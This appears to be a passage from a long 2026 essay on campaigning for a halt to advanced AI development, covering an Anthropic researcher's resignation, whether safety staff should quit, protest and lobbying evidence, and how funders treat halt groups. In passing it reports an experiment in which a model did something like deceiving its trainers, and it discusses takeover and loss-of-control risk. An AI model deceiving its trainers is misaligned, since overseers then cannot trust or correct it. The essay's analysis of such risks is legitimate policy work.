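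Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. His resignation is therefore an insider's judgement about incentives rather than evidence of misconduct.

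The announcement had more than 115 million views within two days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. They suggested measures ranging from a compulsory "kill switch" to the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar were preparing. But the Republican leaders who controlled both chambers gave no sign of acting quickly, and the House had four working days left before the election. One senior Democrat said privately that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

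In October, Coxon and other former insiders testified to the New York City Council. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't tell the council how big the risk was. A city council can't halt AI development, but hearings like this make companies publicly answer questions they might prefer to avoid.

Most resignations have much less effect. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned and warned in a letter that the world was in peril. The OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned the same week (Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026)). Sharma was more senior than Coxon, but nothing comparable followed in Congress. Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers* attributes the difference largely to timing, because the Hugging Face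 incident and a run of mathematical breakthroughs had already made people uneasy. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal*, and Kokotajlo happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day.

The same essay argues that the episode did harm. It says that complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and that people who want no regulation will use the panic as an excuse to ignore smaller dangers, such as attacks on infrastructure. Some probably will, but in the first few days more politicians seem to have taken AI risk seriously than were put off.

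Coxon's resignation visibly affected politics but had no clear effect on the companies. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than three weeks later, but it cited the model's test results. Resigning to be heard is halt advocacy, or something close to it, so its likely effect is best compared with that of other campaigning.

### Whether safety researchers should leave

Coxon urged other researchers at AI companies to consider whether to stay quiet, and a long argument followed over whether safety staff should leave too.

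Those who want concerned staff to leave AI companies say that much safety work hides faults without fixing them. One critic cited "Sydney", the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model. The critic thought later improvements were superficial, and that commercial progress would have stopped if alignment researchers had refused to keep patching such problems. Safety research can also make products better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, was a safety technique before it helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

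The usual reply to calls to resign is that the company would find someone else. One reader of *Do you work at an AI lab?*, which urges staff to resign, put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 50% but still advised them to stay. The reader expected most replacements to be almost as good at the research and to care far less about the danger. The reader also thought it would be better to have worried people in place when many employees try to persuade their bosses to pause.

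The argument that someone else would do the same job gives people who build models a stronger reason to stay than people who make them safer. A model-builder who is easy to replace does little to slow the company by leaving, but a safety researcher who is equally easy to replace adds little safety by staying. To justify staying on these grounds, a safety researcher has to be able to say what they would do that a replacement wouldn't.

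Elon Musk's xAI gives a rough idea of what happens when an AI company has few researchers who think far ahead about alignment. Its Grok chatbot has embarrassed it repeatedly, once by calling itself "MechaHitler". Critics of working inside AI companies take this as a sign that safety staff keep the other companies' products saleable. But xAI kept building models, and observers mostly blamed xAI rather than AI in general. If the safety staff left OpenAI, its products might get worse without anyone concluding that the whole industry should stop.

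Another participant compared Anthropic with OpenAI, assuming that Anthropic spends much more on ordinary alignment work. Anthropic's models were substantially better at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards, but the overall difference was far less than tenfold. This suggests that more of the same work brings limited returns, though the evidence is weak because the companies differ in many ways and learn from each other's published research.

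Whether a safety researcher does net harm by speeding up AI depends on how much their work improves the odds of survival and how much it shortens the time left, which people rarely compare. An opponent of quitting argued that raising the companies' chance of aligning superintelligence from 20% to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. A critic replied that the same person might also leave everyone less time. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 researchers at the leading companies, so on average each of them brings superintelligence forward by less than two hours for every year they work. If an extra year before superintelligence raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, that lost time lowers it by about 0.0004 points, a twenty-fifth of the 0.01 points gained.

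By this estimate, even a safety researcher who sped up AI as much as the average colleague would do more good than harm, if the gain is real. But a gain of 0.01 points is generous, because 5,000 people who each added that much would together add 50 points. A pessimist who shares MIRI's views would put the gain close to zero, and then even a tiny acceleration would outweigh it. A discovery as commercially useful as reinforcement learning from human feedback could also do far more harm than the average colleague's work.

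The most contentious argument for leaving AI companies is that if safety staff prevent warning shots, accidents that frighten people without killing many, the public may never demand a halt. The head of a programme that trains safety researchers, some of whom go on to work at the companies, admitted an obvious interest in the question. He replied that the next accident might be lethal and that careless companies would cause warning shots anyway. He also argued that researchers would need reasonably trustworthy AIs to help them during a pause.

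A member of OpenAI's alignment team, who admitted to being biased, told colleagues to distrust any argument for making things worse now so that they can be better later. The researcher thought that people who try this tend to cause the harm without getting the benefit, and that no one can control how bad the next accident will be. Others answered that declining to prevent an accident is different from causing one, and that a reckless company never faces the consequences of its recklessness if someone always cleans up after it.

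The warning seems right about anyone who would choose a job in the hope of more accidents. The Hugging Face incident influenced politics without killing anyone, but that was partly luck. The warning doesn't apply to researchers who leave because they expect to make AI safer from outside, such as at METR, Redwood or another group that tests the companies' models. Some experiments are harder to do outside the companies. One researcher said the ones he found most exciting would cost tens of millions of dollars per attempt on rented chips, which few nonprofits can afford.

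The type of work also matters. Both sides saw little harm in keeping secure records of what a company's AIs do, especially if an independent body can read them, or in pressing the company to admit outside assessors. Studying a model's internal workings is valuable too, but managers may rely on it too much, or keep adjusting a model until it passes the test. Training a model to look well behaved is the hardest work to defend if the underlying fault remains.

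Staying at an AI company to raise the alarm is less reliable than it sounds. Companies may show their most worrying results only to senior staff, and an employee who speaks out once may lose access to sensitive information. There may also be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious, so someone waiting for the right time to give their one warning could wait too long. Having a few concerned people inside is still useful, because outsiders learned about the worst of OpenAI's summer partly from the company's own records. But that is a better reason for some people to stay than for many more to join.

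### Bargaining while the company still needs people

Employees who act together have sometimes forced a company to change what it does. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. Fortune (2026) reports that Google staff think layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened their position since then.

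In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to quit together, and he was soon reinstated. Brookings' *Researchers united* attributes their power to scarcity, quoting a technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The episode is strong evidence that staff can overrule a board. But they used that power to restore a popular boss when their own shares were at stake. It would be harder to unite them behind something that made those shares worth less.

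Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* argues that concerned staff should use their leverage soon, because they are working to make themselves unnecessary. If people do all of a company's research and 200 of its 1,000 researchers walk out, it loses roughly a fifth of its output. If AI does 80% of the research and carries on without them, the company loses about 4%. The AIs are unlikely to join the strike, and Bayesian Investor's *Should you honor an AI's picket line* (2026) points out that a company could restore an uncooperative AI from a backup.

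Staff leverage might rise before it vanishes, because while AI does most of the work but still needs people for a few crucial steps, losing those people could stop the work entirely. But there would be few of them, and the company could choose them for their loyalty. One participant in the debate thought threats to leave would be worthless within 3 to 24 months. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to be able to replace all of a company's researchers during 2027, which would leave about a year at most.

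A joint threat also needs a demand that the company can meet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI leaders that they may soon need to slow down but that none can risk doing so alone. Employees who demanded that their company stop might only hand the lead to a rival. They could more realistically ask it to admit outside inspectors, publish its test results, or lobby for an international agreement. Some participants suggested the last of these, with employees striking or resigning if the company refused and a few staying to report what happened next.

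Many employees signed the July letter on pacing AI development, but it wasn't a threat. Willison (2026) lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the early signatories, and they were not giving in to their staff by signing. The letter is better evidence that staff and leaders at these companies share a worry than that staff can make their leaders act on it.

### Staying and asking for a halt

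Some halt advocates propose that safety researchers keep their jobs but say publicly, whenever they discuss their work, that the AI race is reckless and that they would rather governments stopped everyone, including their own employer. One advocate argued that politicians don't believe the companies' warnings because nobody inside the companies asks for a halt, and that even a dozen respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

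A safety researcher at Google DeepMind doubted that public statements by employees would work. Before the July letter, the researcher said that it would be a shock if more than 50 employees across the industry made one, and that those who did would probably lose permission to speak to journalists and might lead senior managers to see safety staff in general as troublemakers. The researcher preferred to make the case in internal memos and discussions, where colleagues would see it, and to save influence for particular decisions.

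The advocate answered that if a company punishes people for a passing remark that leading scientists also make, its safety researchers are making it look respectable and should work elsewhere. A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind had changed their mind on this question. While at the companies, they had felt a vague fear of speaking publicly, but in hindsight they often could not find anything specific to be afraid of.

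The response to Coxon's resignation was a partial test of whether concerned staff can have influence without quitting. Two Anthropic employees publicly supported him and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried (Nolan). Solender's report quotes both as evidence that Coxon was not alone, so their words reached politicians while they kept their access.

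These statements are still weaker than the proposal, since they describe the danger without asking governments to stop everyone. The July letter drew far more than 50 signatures, but it asks only for the tools to slow AI down. Speaking out is also easier at Anthropic, whose leaders say similar things, than at a company that denies the problem. Openly asking for a halt still seems worthwhile for pessimists who favour one and already work at an AI company. It takes little research time and makes it harder for the company to use their presence as a sign that all is well. If they lose their influence by asking, it was probably too weak to be a good reason for staying.

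## Whether protest or lobbying does more for a halt

Employees who ask for a halt from inside a company join a campaign that outsiders run. The outsiders disagree about whom to persuade first. PauseAI wants enough voters to demand a halt that politicians feel they have to respond. ControlAI, MIRI and think tanks such as the French CeSIA mostly talk directly to legislators, officials and advisers.

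### Two ways to move a government

PauseAI thinks other groups already make the argument well, but that politicians lack a reason to act on it. In February 2026 a member of the European Parliament told PauseAI she agreed with its position but needed more public support. The AI industry can pay for full-time lobbyists, while a worried public has little influence until someone organises it. PauseAI therefore trains volunteers to recruit others and write to their representatives, and holds protests to show how many people care. It wants this in place before a crisis, because a public outcry may last only a few weeks.

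Groups that brief politicians start from the premise that most politicians know little about AI risk. CeSIA's head thinks that between 100 and 1,000 people will determine how far governments go, and that many of them have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. A small organisation could hold those conversations, since twenty people with two meetings a week each would hold about 2,000 a year, enough to meet 1,000 decision-makers twice.

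A sympathetic critic of PauseAI pointed out that the US administration had banned one of Anthropic's Fable models though no public movement had asked for it, so politicians evidently don't always need public pressure to act. PauseAI replied that a ban one president imposes overnight can disappear just as fast, and that a treaty needs support that outlasts a president. Both points seem right. A few officials could start a halt, but keeping it going for decades against a rich industry's opposition would be hard if voters didn't care.

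### What the campaigns have done

Nearly all the available counts come from the campaigns themselves. The most impressive are in ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, which reports briefings with more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024.

| Group | Results | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | More than 400 lawmakers briefed in the US, Britain, Canada and Germany; over 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign | ControlAI |
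| PauseAI | Groups in more than 15 countries, "thousands" of supporters and volunteers, about 300 people at its largest march (London, February 2026) | PauseAI |
| PauseAI UK | 63 politicians signed an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind | PauseAI UK |
| PauseAI US, a separate organisation | About 30 local groups; meetings with congressional offices for at least 60 volunteers at a 2026 conference | A MIRI employee who took part |
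| CeSIA | First to present on loss of control at three major international institutions, as far as it knows | CeSIA's head |

MIRI's main contributions have been its draft treaty and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which are harder to count.

The 125 British parliamentarians who support ControlAI's campaign make up fewer than one in ten members of the two houses, and some of them sit in the unelected House of Lords. A politician also risks much less by supporting a campaign than by voting to shut down an industry. Still, 125 is a lot for a cause that hardly any politician would discuss a few years ago. The best evidence of what one person can add comes from Canada. According to CeSIA's head, a single ControlAI employee there put together a cross-party group of MPs and prompted a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence.

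In an August 2025 letter, PauseAI UK accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but a couple of months after the letter it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK thinks the letter was part of the reason, and it may have been, but the only public evidence is the timing.

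The London march is a reason to treat such accounts with some care. PauseAI wrote that, at a meeting after the march, people who had joined because of AI's present harms came to support a pause. Someone who attended the meeting said that nobody there seemed to change their mind, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march.

None of these groups can show what the lawmakers would have done without them. Researchers have at least tried to answer that kind of question about protest.

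### What protests have achieved

People protest where a cause is already popular, so comparing places with and without protests proves little about the protests' effect. Researchers can get around this by using rain, which keeps some people at home. Whether it rains on a given day is close to random once they account for how often it usually rains in that place.

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, applied this idea to the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part. They compared 2,758 counties, counting a rally as rainy if at least a tenth of an inch fell. In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, an average of 15% of a county's population voted Republican, and the share was about one percentage point higher where the day of the rallies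 had been dry. Each additional protester seems to have produced about twelve more Republican votes, though this assumes that rain affected the vote only by reducing attendance and not, for example, by making the rallies duller.

The dry counties also had roughly twice as many protesters a year later, and members of Congress whose districts had large rallies voted more conservatively. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies worked mainly by bringing together local people who then kept organising. If they are right, a protest can help PauseAI even when no politician notices it.

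The best review of this research is Michael Dickens's *Do Protests Work?* (2025), which relies only on natural experiments. Dickens had donated to PauseAI US and says he would prefer to find that protests work. The table shows the results he reports.

| Protest | Estimated effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share up 1.6 points | Few; the results survived most checks |
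| Earth Day, 1970 | Support for environmental spending up 0.9 points in later surveys | Could be chance, though the effect on young people was clearer |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of female candidates up 2.5 points | Rain did not predict attendance, so the researchers used other weather measures |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share up 2.7 points | The method also found "effects" of rain in weeks before the protests |
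| Violent protests of the 1960s | Democratic vote share among white people down 5.6 points | One country in one unusual decade |

Dickens leaves out the Black Lives Matter study because it failed a check. From the studies of the Tea Party and the Women's March, he calculates that if another 1% of the population protests, the cause gains about 12 points of vote share. If he assumes that each of those studies had an equally precise, unpublished counterpart that found no effect, the estimate falls to about 6 points and could easily be due to chance. He is still 90% confident that protests work in some contexts. That seems reasonable as long as "some contexts" means large, peaceful, nationwide protests in the United States, since only studies of those passed his checks.

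The results for violence come from Omar Wasow's study of black-led protests in the 1960s. According to a summary by PoliSciData, peaceful protests were associated with a gain of 1.6–2.5% for Democratic presidential candidates in nearby counties, while violent ones in 1968 probably moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans and may have decided the election. The evidence on peaceful protests is weaker, because Wasow used rain only to study the violent ones. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Ryan Enos warns that the comparison with today is difficult, because racial tension was then close to its peak for the century and the riots were far more destructive than recent unrest. But another study found that a riot in Los Angeles made local voters more liberal on some school funding measures, and an experiment with citizens and officials found that violent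 protests earned disapproval but also concessions. PauseAI rejects violence on principle, and these findings give it no practical reason to reconsider.

### Disruption and radical flanks

Peaceful protesters can still block roads or interrupt events. This may annoy people but also make milder groups look more reasonable, which researchers call the radical flank effect. The best-known example involves Just Stop Oil, a British group that disrupted traffic in 2022. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites polls in which support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate green group, rose from 50.4% just before a wave of these protests to 53.7% just after. The fund pays for disruptive climate activism, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. According to the Big Issue, the researchers who studied the protests also found that people who had seen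 them were more likely to volunteer and to contact their MP.

Other studies disagree. Commons Library's *Disruptive Protest Tactics* describes experiments in which extreme tactics by animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion activists lowered support for their causes. It also reports that a disruption of the Grand National, a British horse race, worsened attitudes towards animals at first, but that attitudes had improved six months later. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a broader test, in which researchers collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protest over two years, drew a random sample of 100, weighted towards widely read ones, and showed them to a fairly representative group of adults. The preliminary results were mostly positive, which is mildly reassuring because most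 people see protests only in the news.

In a discussion of *Protest Movements*, a report on their effectiveness, one critic objected that people may tell pollsters what they think the pollsters want to hear, and that news coverage of a protest could make this worse. The critic also noted that if researchers ran a thousand studies of a useless tactic, about fifty would appear to show that it worked.

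### Whether the results apply to AI

The smallest estimate of attendance at the Tea Party rallies is nearly 1,500 times the size of the London march. If each of the 300 marchers had produced twelve votes, that would have been about 3,600 votes in a country where tens of millions vote. Tea Party supporters also had a major party to vote for, but no major party in Britain or the United States campaigns for a halt, so people who come to want one can't easily vote for it.

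PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled very roughly every seven months. At that rate, a British march would match the smallest estimate of Tea Party turnout, as a share of the population, in early 2031, and would reach the million people PauseAI UK hopes for at the end of 2032. If AI can replace AI companies' researchers during 2027, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect, steady growth won't be enough, and PauseAI needs some event to make attendance jump. PauseAI UK's account of how it might succeed includes a non-existential AI catastrophe.

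Climate Advocacy Lab's *Protest Movements* concludes that most protest movements achieve little, but that a small share achieve enough to justify funding a range of them. It finds solid evidence that protests shift opinion by 2–5% and less evidence that they change policy. PauseAI therefore looks like a typical out, unlikely to succeed but possibly very valuable if it does. The research on large protests is much better evidence for that possible value than for any claim about the marches PauseAI can hold now.

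While PauseAI is this small, its letters to politicians may be more useful than its marches. A British MP has about 70,000 constituents, and twenty of them asking for a meeting about the same unusual subject would stand out. In Tasmania, an MP offered a PauseAI volunteer a meeting in response to a single letter. Another Australian volunteer, a maths teacher with no political connections, started emailing politicians in early 2025 and reports slow progress with some of them. The teacher reasons that fifty well-connected people would do this better but aren't doing it.

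### What a conversation can change

The evidence on persuasion is discouraging for both camps. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied deep canvassing, in which trained volunteers talk with people on their doorsteps for about ten minutes and listen as well as argue. CeSIA's head cites an average effect of about 0.08 standard deviations, which would move someone in the middle of public opinion past about 3% of the population. Brief contact from an election campaign has almost no effect on how people vote.

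CeSIA's head infers that a half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff, who has twenty other priorities, achieves almost nothing by itself. Politicians need to hear the same message several times from people who don't appear to be working together. Funders and organisers should therefore stop assuming that an institution is "covered" because someone once gave a talk there.

The advice about repetition is sensible, but the canvassing result may understate what briefings can achieve. Canvassers usually discuss subjects people have already taken sides on. An official who has never thought about loss of control has no settled opinion to defend and might learn a good deal in half an hour. A lobbyist also doesn't have to persuade the average official, since one meeting in fifty can be enough if it produces a legislator willing to sponsor a bill. However, politicians are used to being polite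 to visitors, which can make meetings hard to judge, as a MIRI employee noticed when trying to assess the PauseAI US meetings in Washington.

### Whether political will is the bottleneck

In an essay from the summer of 2026, CeSIA's head argued that the field mainly lacks political will rather than research, but warned readers to discount the argument because CeSIA does the kind of work it recommends.

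The essay describes a ladder of beliefs that a policymaker has to climb. At Level 0, the lowest rung, a person has at least had a conversation about advanced AI and its dangers. The median senior policymaker whom CeSIA's head meets starts below that. In the United States, 40 current members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, and the essay puts their remarks at Level 0 or 1. It counts roughly three members at Level 3, apparently senators Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders, who have all introduced bills on the subject.

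The essay says the number of such members has doubled about every 5.5 months since early 2023, when there were only a handful. These figures are inconsistent. If a handful means five, growth to 40 is three doublings in about 40 months, or one every 13 months. The difference matters to anyone who thinks time is short, because half of Congress would have discussed the subject by late 2027 at the faster rate, but not until the middle of 2029 at the slower one. Even then, most would only be on the first rungs.

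The essay's other main figure is that American AI governance employs about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. It is based on a 2025 estimate, also from an advocacy group, of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates. CeSIA's head would like the ratio to be 1:1, or even three advocates to each researcher. Reaching 1:1 without new hires would require about 73 researchers to become advocates.

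The essay cites a rating of AI companies' safety practices as evidence that a lack of ideas isn't the obstacle. The best company, Anthropic, scored 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found anywhere in the industry would have scored 59%. Much of the possible improvement therefore requires no new research. The essay also cites Greenblatt, who estimates a lower risk of takeover when governments cooperate.

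This is good evidence that more political will would be valuable, but weaker evidence that one more advocate would produce any. Greenblatt's figures don't measure what one more person adds, and the ratio of researchers to advocates shows only which field is more crowded. A company that scored 59% might still be unable to align a superintelligence.

The essay also criticises advocates for hiding what they think. Officials can't be expected to respond to a danger that even worried groups don't mention. CeSIA once removed the page about risks from its website to look more respectable, which its head now regrets. About ten organisations that privately worry about catastrophe sent an international consultation a joint statement that named no risks. CeSIA declined to sign it. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risk, though a reader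 found that about 7% raised loss of control more broadly.

A rival explanation is that officials have heard about AGI and dismissed it. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, reported after a summit in Delhi that many people in international policy regard the idea as an American fixation and find it slightly embarrassing to discuss. If so, more briefings by people close to American companies could make matters worse. CeSIA's head replies that this is a reason to use advocates with no ties to those companies, and notes that Ball himself changed some minds at the summit.

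### Waiting for a disaster

Some people think protest and lobbying are largely unnecessary. Aviation rules followed crashes, and nuclear rules tightened after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A frightening AI accident might persuade more politicians in a week than campaigners could in years. On this view, the best preparation would be to work out how to verify a treaty and wait.

CeSIA's head answers that an accident becomes a turning point only if people are ready to see it as one. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says people must already believe that such an event would show AI is dangerous, they must recognise it quickly, and it must point to an obvious next step. AI researchers once broadly agreed that catching a model deceiving its trainers would be a reason to shut everything down. But when Anthropic published an experiment in which a model did something like that, experts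 spent the following days arguing about whether it counted.

CeSIA's head admits that Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, may have done more for political awareness than every campaign group combined. But in meetings, the interest it raised among officials was mostly limited to cybersecurity, and many suspected Anthropic of hype.

The Hugging Face incident became public a few days after the essay's last dated addition, on 11 July, so it tested both views. It moved people faster than meetings had. But the first to move were mostly people who were already worried, such as the employees who signed the letter on pacing and Sanders, whom the essay had already placed near the top of its ladder. President Trump still rejected global rules in November. This fits the view that an accident mainly strengthens people who already understand the danger. It doesn't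 show that campaigners had persuaded those people, since many of them probably reached their views without campaigners' help.

A pessimist can prepare without settling the dispute. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a serious but survivable accident while a halt is still possible, and years of groundwork would raise the chance of a halt after such an accident from 10% to 15%. The groundwork would then add two percentage points to the overall chance of a halt, even if it persuaded no one beforehand. Someone who expects no warning at all can rely only on persuasion that happens without one.

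### When the two approaches help or hurt each other

A legislator who hears from both an expert and worried constituents has a reason to act and some protection in doing so. ControlAI says its British supporters signed up partly because the public had sent them thousands of messages, so the most successful briefing group already relies on the kind of pressure PauseAI wants to build. In Germany the two groups work closely together. At the PauseAI US conference, the MIRI employee explained the technology to a congressional office while a PauseAI organiser explained the policy. The MIRI employee thought it was the best meeting of the trip.

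Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* found no empirical research on what protests add when campaigners combine them with other tactics. It cites campaigns against battery cages in which protests seem to have helped persuade companies to change, but it can't separate their effect from that of the campaigners' other tactics.

The approaches can also hinder each other. Officials may stop inviting a think tank that they come to see as a protest group. People who want a pause sometimes avoid PauseAI, and the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. The leader of PauseAI US has publicly criticised people at other safety groups for their contacts with AI companies. One of those people said the attacks made it hard to work with PauseAI US, while a colleague of the leader defended the principle that joining an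 AI company is wrong. PauseAI has different leadership elsewhere, but it still faces some of the consequences because it uses the same name.

A larger movement would also be harder to keep focused on a halt. One of PauseAI's Australian organisers estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. These members make the movement bigger, but a politician could satisfy many of them with rules on jobs or data centres. Benson-Tilsen, who supports campaigning for a halt, passed on a related worry that skilled political operators might capture the movement. AI companies could, for instance, set up a body to decide which research is safe, and use it to block every project but their own. PauseAI's answer is to keep one clear demand and withdraw its name from any group that abandons it. That should keep its own chapters committed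 to the demand, but it gives PauseAI no control over the many other people who dislike AI.

Party politics may be the most serious risk in the United States. The Tea Party gained influence by strengthening one party, and most members of Congress who called for urgent action this autumn were Democrats. If Republicans came to see a halt as a Democratic cause, lobbyists would find it harder to persuade a Republican president, whose agreement any halt before 2029 would need. PauseAI's non-partisan policy is therefore worth keeping even when it slows recruitment.

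For the next year or two, someone who can get meetings with officials will probably do more for a halt by briefing them than by marching, because there are few officials to brief and a march of several hundred people changes hardly any votes. Most people can't get those meetings, but they can write to their own representatives and persuade neighbours to do the same, which a lobbyist from Washington or London can't do for them.

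## Why funders back or avoid halt advocacy

Groups that want a halt need money to pay lobbyists and organisers, but they receive very little of what donors give to AI safety. Many of their supporters blame the funders' connections and preferences. The funders have said little about their reasons, though much of their spending is public.

### Who pays for what

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. It reports no comparable figure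 for its AI policy work.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes money from the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, is the large funder most willing to back political campaigns, including PauseAI's. It also funds research. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists SFF and Coefficient Giving among the backers of FAR.AI, a technical safety group. The Future of Life Institute mainly runs its own campaigns, using a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

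Campaigns for ordinary AI regulation have recently become much richer. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes a nonprofit that wants more transparency and oversight and has ties to political action committees (PACs) supporting candidates in both parties. The table compares its funds with those of research groups and halt advocates.

| Organisation | Purpose | Money |
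|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Over $1 billion in 2026 |
| Resolution | Alignment research | $160 million in one grant |
| Public First Action | AI regulation | $80 million raised by June 2026 |
| Redwood Research | AI control and other safety research | Over $70 million for two years |
| FAR.AI | Technical safety research | Over $30 million committed in 2025 |
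| MIRI | A halt | About $8 million projected for 2026 |
| PauseAI US | A halt | $440,000 projected for a year |

ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025 and calls its budget small. Even if it spent $10 million a year, the three halt groups together would spend less than 2% of Coefficient Giving's total in the table. No comparable total exists for human enhancement, but Benson-Tilsen says the field is short of money, and none of the large grants Coefficient Giving describes fund it.

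MIRI is the best funded of the halt groups with public budgets. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the SFF, together little more than half its target. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million, roughly tripling MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz supplied about three fifths of the new money, and the 350 donors about a ninth.

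ControlAI wants to be much bigger, and in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* it estimates that $50 million a year would give it about a 10% chance of securing an international ban on superintelligence, and $500 million about 30%. The smaller budget would include $16 million for advertising and about 18 people to brief Congress. ControlAI says these probabilities are mostly gut feeling. It lists six things that would have to happen, such as the issue becoming one of the ten most prominent in the United States. For the total to reach 10%, each would need about a 68% chance of happening once the earlier ones had. One reader thought ControlAI was enormously overestimating its chances and asked to see its forecasting record. But a large funder could pay for a year's trial without believing the 10% estimate, since $50 million is less than a third of the Resolution grant.

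### The reasons funders give

Few funders have published their reasons for not backing halt advocacy, and most accounts of those reasons come from applicants they turned down. Coefficient Giving says only that it will keep turning down many proposals, even good ones, to focus on its most important bets, and that its main constraint is a shortage of staff.

Karnofsky's 2023 case for ordinary safety work is the closest thing to a published explanation of why funders avoid halt advocacy. A funder who shares his hopes for that work has less reason to fund advocacy for a halt that governments will probably refuse, and may prefer measures that companies or legislators might accept this year. Funders and halt advocates would still disagree about how likely each approach is to work even if every funder sold its shares in AI companies.

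Funders also fear that a campaign could do damage. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, by a former employee of a lobbying group that closed, explains that a failed research project usually only wastes money, whereas a failed campaign could make AI safety a partisan cause or leave a country with a bad law. Congress seldom repeals laws outright, so a bad one could last for decades. Some funders worry that a clumsy lobbyist will use up a congressional office's limited patience with the subject.

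The former employee replies that AI is becoming a partisan subject anyway, and that legislators can write an expiry date into a law. The 2026 elections support the first point. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a PAC that started with more than $100 million to discourage regulation, and rival safety PACs that have become a major source of campaign money. Staying out of politics would no longer keep AI from becoming partisan, although a careless campaign could still make the divisions worse.

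The results of halt advocacy are also hard to judge, because funders can't tell whether a legislator would have acted without a particular meeting. A funder who demands proof of results will therefore tend to choose research, which produces papers they can read, even though a paper's effect on the risk of extinction may be just as hard to establish.

Tax law is a more concrete obstacle. Most American lobbying groups are "501(c)(4)" organisations, named after a section of the tax code, and donors can't deduct gifts to them. Many foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money already set aside for charity) can't give to them. The former employee estimates that this closes off about 38% of American giving. Founders Pledge, for example, excludes 501(c)(4)s from its recommendations. These restrictions help explain why ControlAI has trouble raising money from foundations, but they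 would not explain similar trouble at MIRI or PauseAI US, because gifts to those two are tax-deductible.

In 2025 the same writer guessed that about 2.5% of AI safety money, or $20 million a year, went to direct advocacy, with a plausible range of 1–15%. The figure was rough because funders don't report every grant, and Public First Action alone has since raised four times as much. Some funders have also changed their approach. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* lists American policy advocacy among the "underfunded" areas it supported in 2025. The recent donations show that donors will fund political work, at least when it aims at regulation.

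### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress from 2023 until it ran out of money in 2025. It wanted independent audits of the most advanced AI models and a government office that could block the release of any model that failed. It also wanted the government to be able to impose a pause, but did not call for one.

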